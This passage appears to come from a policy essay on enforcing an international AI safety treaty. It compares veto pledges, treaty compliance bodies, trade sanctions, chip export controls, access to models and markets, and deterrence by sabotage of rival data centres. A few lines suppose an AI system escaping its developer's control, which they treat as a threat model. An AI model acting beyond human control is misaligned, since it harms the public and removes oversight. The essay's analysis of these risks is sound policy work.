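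Another approach is to persuade the permanent members to limit their own use of the veto. In 2015, France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members voluntarily give it up in cases of mass atrocity. A related code of conduct, which more than 120 states have joined, commits its supporters not to vote against a credible resolution to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. The United States, China and Russia have not joined. Britain and France have, but neither has used its veto since 1989.

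The code would not cover an AI accident, which is not one of those crimes. Governments could write a similar pledge for AI, but it would require each host state to promise not to protect its own industry. A narrower pledge might be easier to obtain, in which the permanent members promise not to veto a request for an independent inquiry but keep their veto over sanctions and force. The United States and China would still risk embarrassment, but neither would give the other a way to shut down its companies.

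### What treaty bodies can do to a defaulter

Treaty bodies do not need the Security Council's permission to respond to a breach. The Paris Agreement has a compliance committee of 12 experts, which must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It can open a case itself if a party fails to submit a national climate target or a required report. It then discusses the problem with the government and can recommend an action plan or help the government find money and expertise. It cannot impose a penalty or tell a government that its target is too weak.

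This kind of committee suits a government that wants to comply but lacks the means. In an AI treaty, it could help a small state set up a testing laboratory, but it could do very little about a host state that had read its evaluators' warnings and decided to take the risk.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, combined help with pressure. In 1995, Russia and several other countries in economic crisis said that they would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The parties accepted that Russia needed more time, but they limited where it could export the chemicals and linked international funding to its progress. Russia closed its last CFC production at the end of 2000, about five years late. It stayed in the treaty because the parties treated its default as a problem to solve, and the funding gave it a reason to end production.

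The Montreal Protocol was stricter with countries that stayed out. From 1990, members could not import the controlled chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export to them either. Members later stopped importing products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from non-members. A non-member could avoid these limits by showing that it met the protocol's standards. This exemption made the rule look less like a punishment for refusing to sign, and an AI treaty could include a similar exemption for non-members whose companies pass the same tests.

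These trade limits became more powerful as more countries joined, because outsiders had fewer places to buy and sell. If an AI treaty without the United States imposed similar limits, its own members would lose access to the leading American models and chips, while American companies could still sell to a large market at home. If the United States and China both joined, almost any remaining country would lose more by staying out than the members would lose by excluding it.

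The standing committee of the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) can also recommend that all parties stop trading in protected species with a member that breaks the rules. In March 2023, CITES suspended this trade with Mexico, which had done too little to stop fishermen from using nets that drown the vaquita, a porpoise close to extinction. CITES lifted the suspension less than three weeks later, after Mexico produced an acceptable plan. The sanction quickly changed what the government promised, but only about a dozen vaquitas were left by then. An AI treaty should therefore keep a suspension in place until inspectors have confirmed that the dangerous work has stopped.

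In April 2021, after the findings about Ltamenah, the conference of the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights as a member. Syria could no longer vote, stand for election to the Executive Council or hold office in the conference, but it kept all its duties under the convention. The conference had never punished a member in this way before, and Russia could not block the suspension because the convention does not give any state a veto.

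The penalty did little harm to Syria's government, and nothing suggests that it led to an honest declaration. Cooperation improved only after the government fell. Losing a vote might matter more under an AI treaty if the conference regularly changed the limits on training or decided which tests companies had to pass. A host state without a vote would have no say in those rules while its competitors did, but it could respond by leaving the treaty.

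### Does enforcement make treaties work?

The most comprehensive evidence on treaties is discouraging. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, by Steven Hoffman, Prativa Baral and colleagues (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2022), gathered 224 evaluations of treaties and combined the results of the 82 that met a higher standard of quality. The evaluations covered treaties on the environment, human rights, the conduct of war, shipping, security, and trade and finance.

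Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Most treaties in other fields had failed to produce theirs, and some appeared to have done harm. The researchers also compared features of treaty design and found that only enforcement mechanisms had the potential to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. They saw reason to doubt the value of a new treaty that neither regulates trade or finance nor contains a means of enforcement.

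For AI, this favours a convention with trade measures over one with broad principles and a friendly committee. But the study can't settle the question. Researchers have evaluated only a tiny share of the more than 250,000 treaties that governments have made, and they have mostly relied on observation because nobody can assign treaties to countries at random. If the countries that accept strict enforcement are those that already intend to comply, enforcement will look more effective than it is.

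Evaluations can also miss some of a treaty's benefits. Many compare countries that joined with countries that did not, which understates the treaty's effect if it changes behaviour in both groups. The Montreal Protocol, for example, led chemical companies to invest in substitutes that they then sold around the world. The average effect of past treaties is also weak evidence about an unusual one. A treaty on advanced AI would regulate a few companies in a few countries, while a human rights treaty has to change the conduct of thousands of police officers and judges.

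Governments often leave out penalties to persuade more states to join a treaty, and the study suggests that such treaties may end up with many members and little effect. But an AI treaty would also be much weaker if a penalty kept the United States or China out. A sensible compromise would be to apply automatic trade measures to a few breaches that are easy to prove, such as failing to declare a data centre, and to use help and publicity for the rest.

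### Chips, models and markets

Governments can apply some forms of economic pressure over AI that are unavailable under most treaties, because AI developers depend on a few suppliers and hope to sell worldwide.

| Form of pressure | Who can use it | Against whom | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips and the machines that make them | The United States, with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | China and other countries that need foreign chips | Installed chips keep working, and the controls are of little use against the United States |
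| Access to leading AI models | Mainly the United States | Foreign governments and companies that use American models | Customers look for other suppliers |
| Access to markets | The European Union and other large groups of buyers | American and Chinese developers that sell abroad | It does not reach models that a company uses only internally |
| Control of rare earths and other materials | China | Chip and electronics makers in other countries | Buyers can develop other sources over time |

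The United States has the most control over chips. American companies design most of the leading ones, and US export rules cover many chips that other countries make with American technology. Since October 2022, Washington has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China. The Netherlands and Japan later restricted sales of chip-making equipment. These controls have made it harder for Chinese companies to build large data centres, but smugglers have brought some chips into China, and China has invested heavily in making its own.

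Chip controls work slowly because they affect what a country can build next. A data centre that already has its chips can run for years without another delivery, so an export ban would be almost useless against a training run due to finish next month. It would be more useful against a much larger run planned for two years from now.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments keep track of every high-end chip and stop smugglers from supplying terrorists and small "pariah states". It does not rely on chip controls to restrain a superpower. The plan is therefore unequal in the same way as R2P's coercive measures, since the weakest states would face the strictest control.

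Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory use chips against the United States, but neither government is likely to try unless it believes it faces a catastrophe. Taiwan could stop selling advanced processors to American developers, but it depends on American weapons for its defence. The Netherlands could stop the Dutch company ASML from supplying chip-making machines, though these contain important American parts.

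China is in a stronger position because it processes most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers use in chip-making equipment and many other products. It announced sweeping export controls on them in October 2025, then suspended the new rules for a year after a deal with Trump. That December, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell one of its better chips in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in December 2026 that both countries had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, according to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026). Governments that bargain with these controls in trade disputes will struggle to present them as neutral penalties for breaking a safety treaty.

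The United States can also cut off access to its AI models. Its June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models affected allies as well as rivals. Anthropic said it did not think the government's security concern justified the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). G7 leaders then discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Macron warned that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026).

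Members of an AI treaty could use a scheme like this to reward compliance by giving capable models only to states that keep the treaty's safety rules. That would appeal to governments without their own developers. But it would leave the United States in control of the reward, and each threat to withdraw access gives other countries another reason to build their own models. Macron responded to the June order by promising more money for French AI. In December, Mistral and ASML agreed to develop European computing capacity for frontier models, Boursorama reports.

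Market access is the main leverage other countries have over American and Chinese developers. Macron proposed at Bridgetown to make it depend on the Paris Call's principles, which could affect some of the largest developers, since Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The call would need much more detail before a regulator could use it this way. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked teeth, and the signatories set no shared limits on risk.

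The common evaluation framework promised in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) would have to come first, because it would give companies a test they could fail, whereas any company can easily claim to accept a principle. Governments may disagree about the test. Libnanews reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

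Macron came closer to a usable rule in an interview with Politico soon after Bridgetown. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, he proposed an international system with requirements for developers and independent tests before they release a model. The European Union could enforce such a rule in its own market. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and require the developer to withdraw the model from sale.

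A company might comply worldwide to sell one product everywhere. But it could also delay its European release, or sell Europeans a weaker model while using a more dangerous one in its own laboratory. Setting conditions on market access therefore gives buyers little control over the training run. They could gain more control by refusing to buy any product from a company that kept an untested system, but they would need inspectors or whistleblowers to discover such a system.

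The host state could also retaliate. Newsmax reports that the Trump administration has threatened tariffs on countries that support carbon taxes on shipping. In October 2025, after such threats, members of the International Maritime Organization voted 57 to 49 to postpone a decision on a shipping levy for a year. A European ban on an American model would probably provoke similar threats.

Europe also needs the companies it would be threatening. Macron calls Europe's dependence on Nvidia's processors "very, very high", according to Hindustan Times' *Emmanuel Macron says Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang poses no security threat*. The EU would be in a stronger position if Japan, India, Canada and Britain applied the same rule at the same time. Washington would then have to punish many trading partners at once, and a developer that refused the tests would lose a much larger share of its customers.

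### Acting without an institution

A state that got no help from the Security Council or a treaty might act alone and cite the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. The doctrine concerns armed groups, so it fits AI badly. An armed group that used AI to attack a foreign country might meet its conditions, but a company that lost control of an AI system would not have intended to attack anyone.

The main danger is that states will stretch the doctrine. Terranova accepts that the right to self-defence covers an imminent attack and expects the meaning of "imminent" to change as new threats appear. A government could use that flexibility to justify striking a project that had not harmed anyone. Terranova also notes that some lawyers judge a host's ability partly by whether it has exercised due diligence and how it has responded to earlier attacks. A small state could therefore gain some protection by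 keeping records of its inspections and investigations. Few governments would attack a nuclear-armed host, even if the law allowed it.

Hendrycks and his colleagues think that superpowers could restrain each other through threats of sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to gain dominance through AI endangers its rivals, because it may lose control of its system or use it against them. The rivals therefore have a reason to disrupt the project, by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by physical attack on its data centres. If each state expects this response, none will make the attempt. Hendrycks and his colleagues argue that the leading powers are already in this position.

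This form of deterrence could restrain the United States and China without a vote in the Security Council, but it carries a serious risk of escalation. During the Cold War, each side could recognise a nuclear attack, but nobody has defined how much AI progress would justify sabotage. A government that discovered an intrusion might not know whether its rival wanted to delay one training run or was preparing for war, and it could retaliate before it found out. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists defining the thresholds and signalling intent among problems with no purely technical solution.

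Its proposed safeguards include clear warnings about how each side would escalate, data centres far from cities, and more openness about what happens inside them. These would reduce the danger, but states under threat of sabotage have a reason to hide their computing power and spread it over many sites. Rivals would then know less about each other's projects and have more reason to assume the worst.
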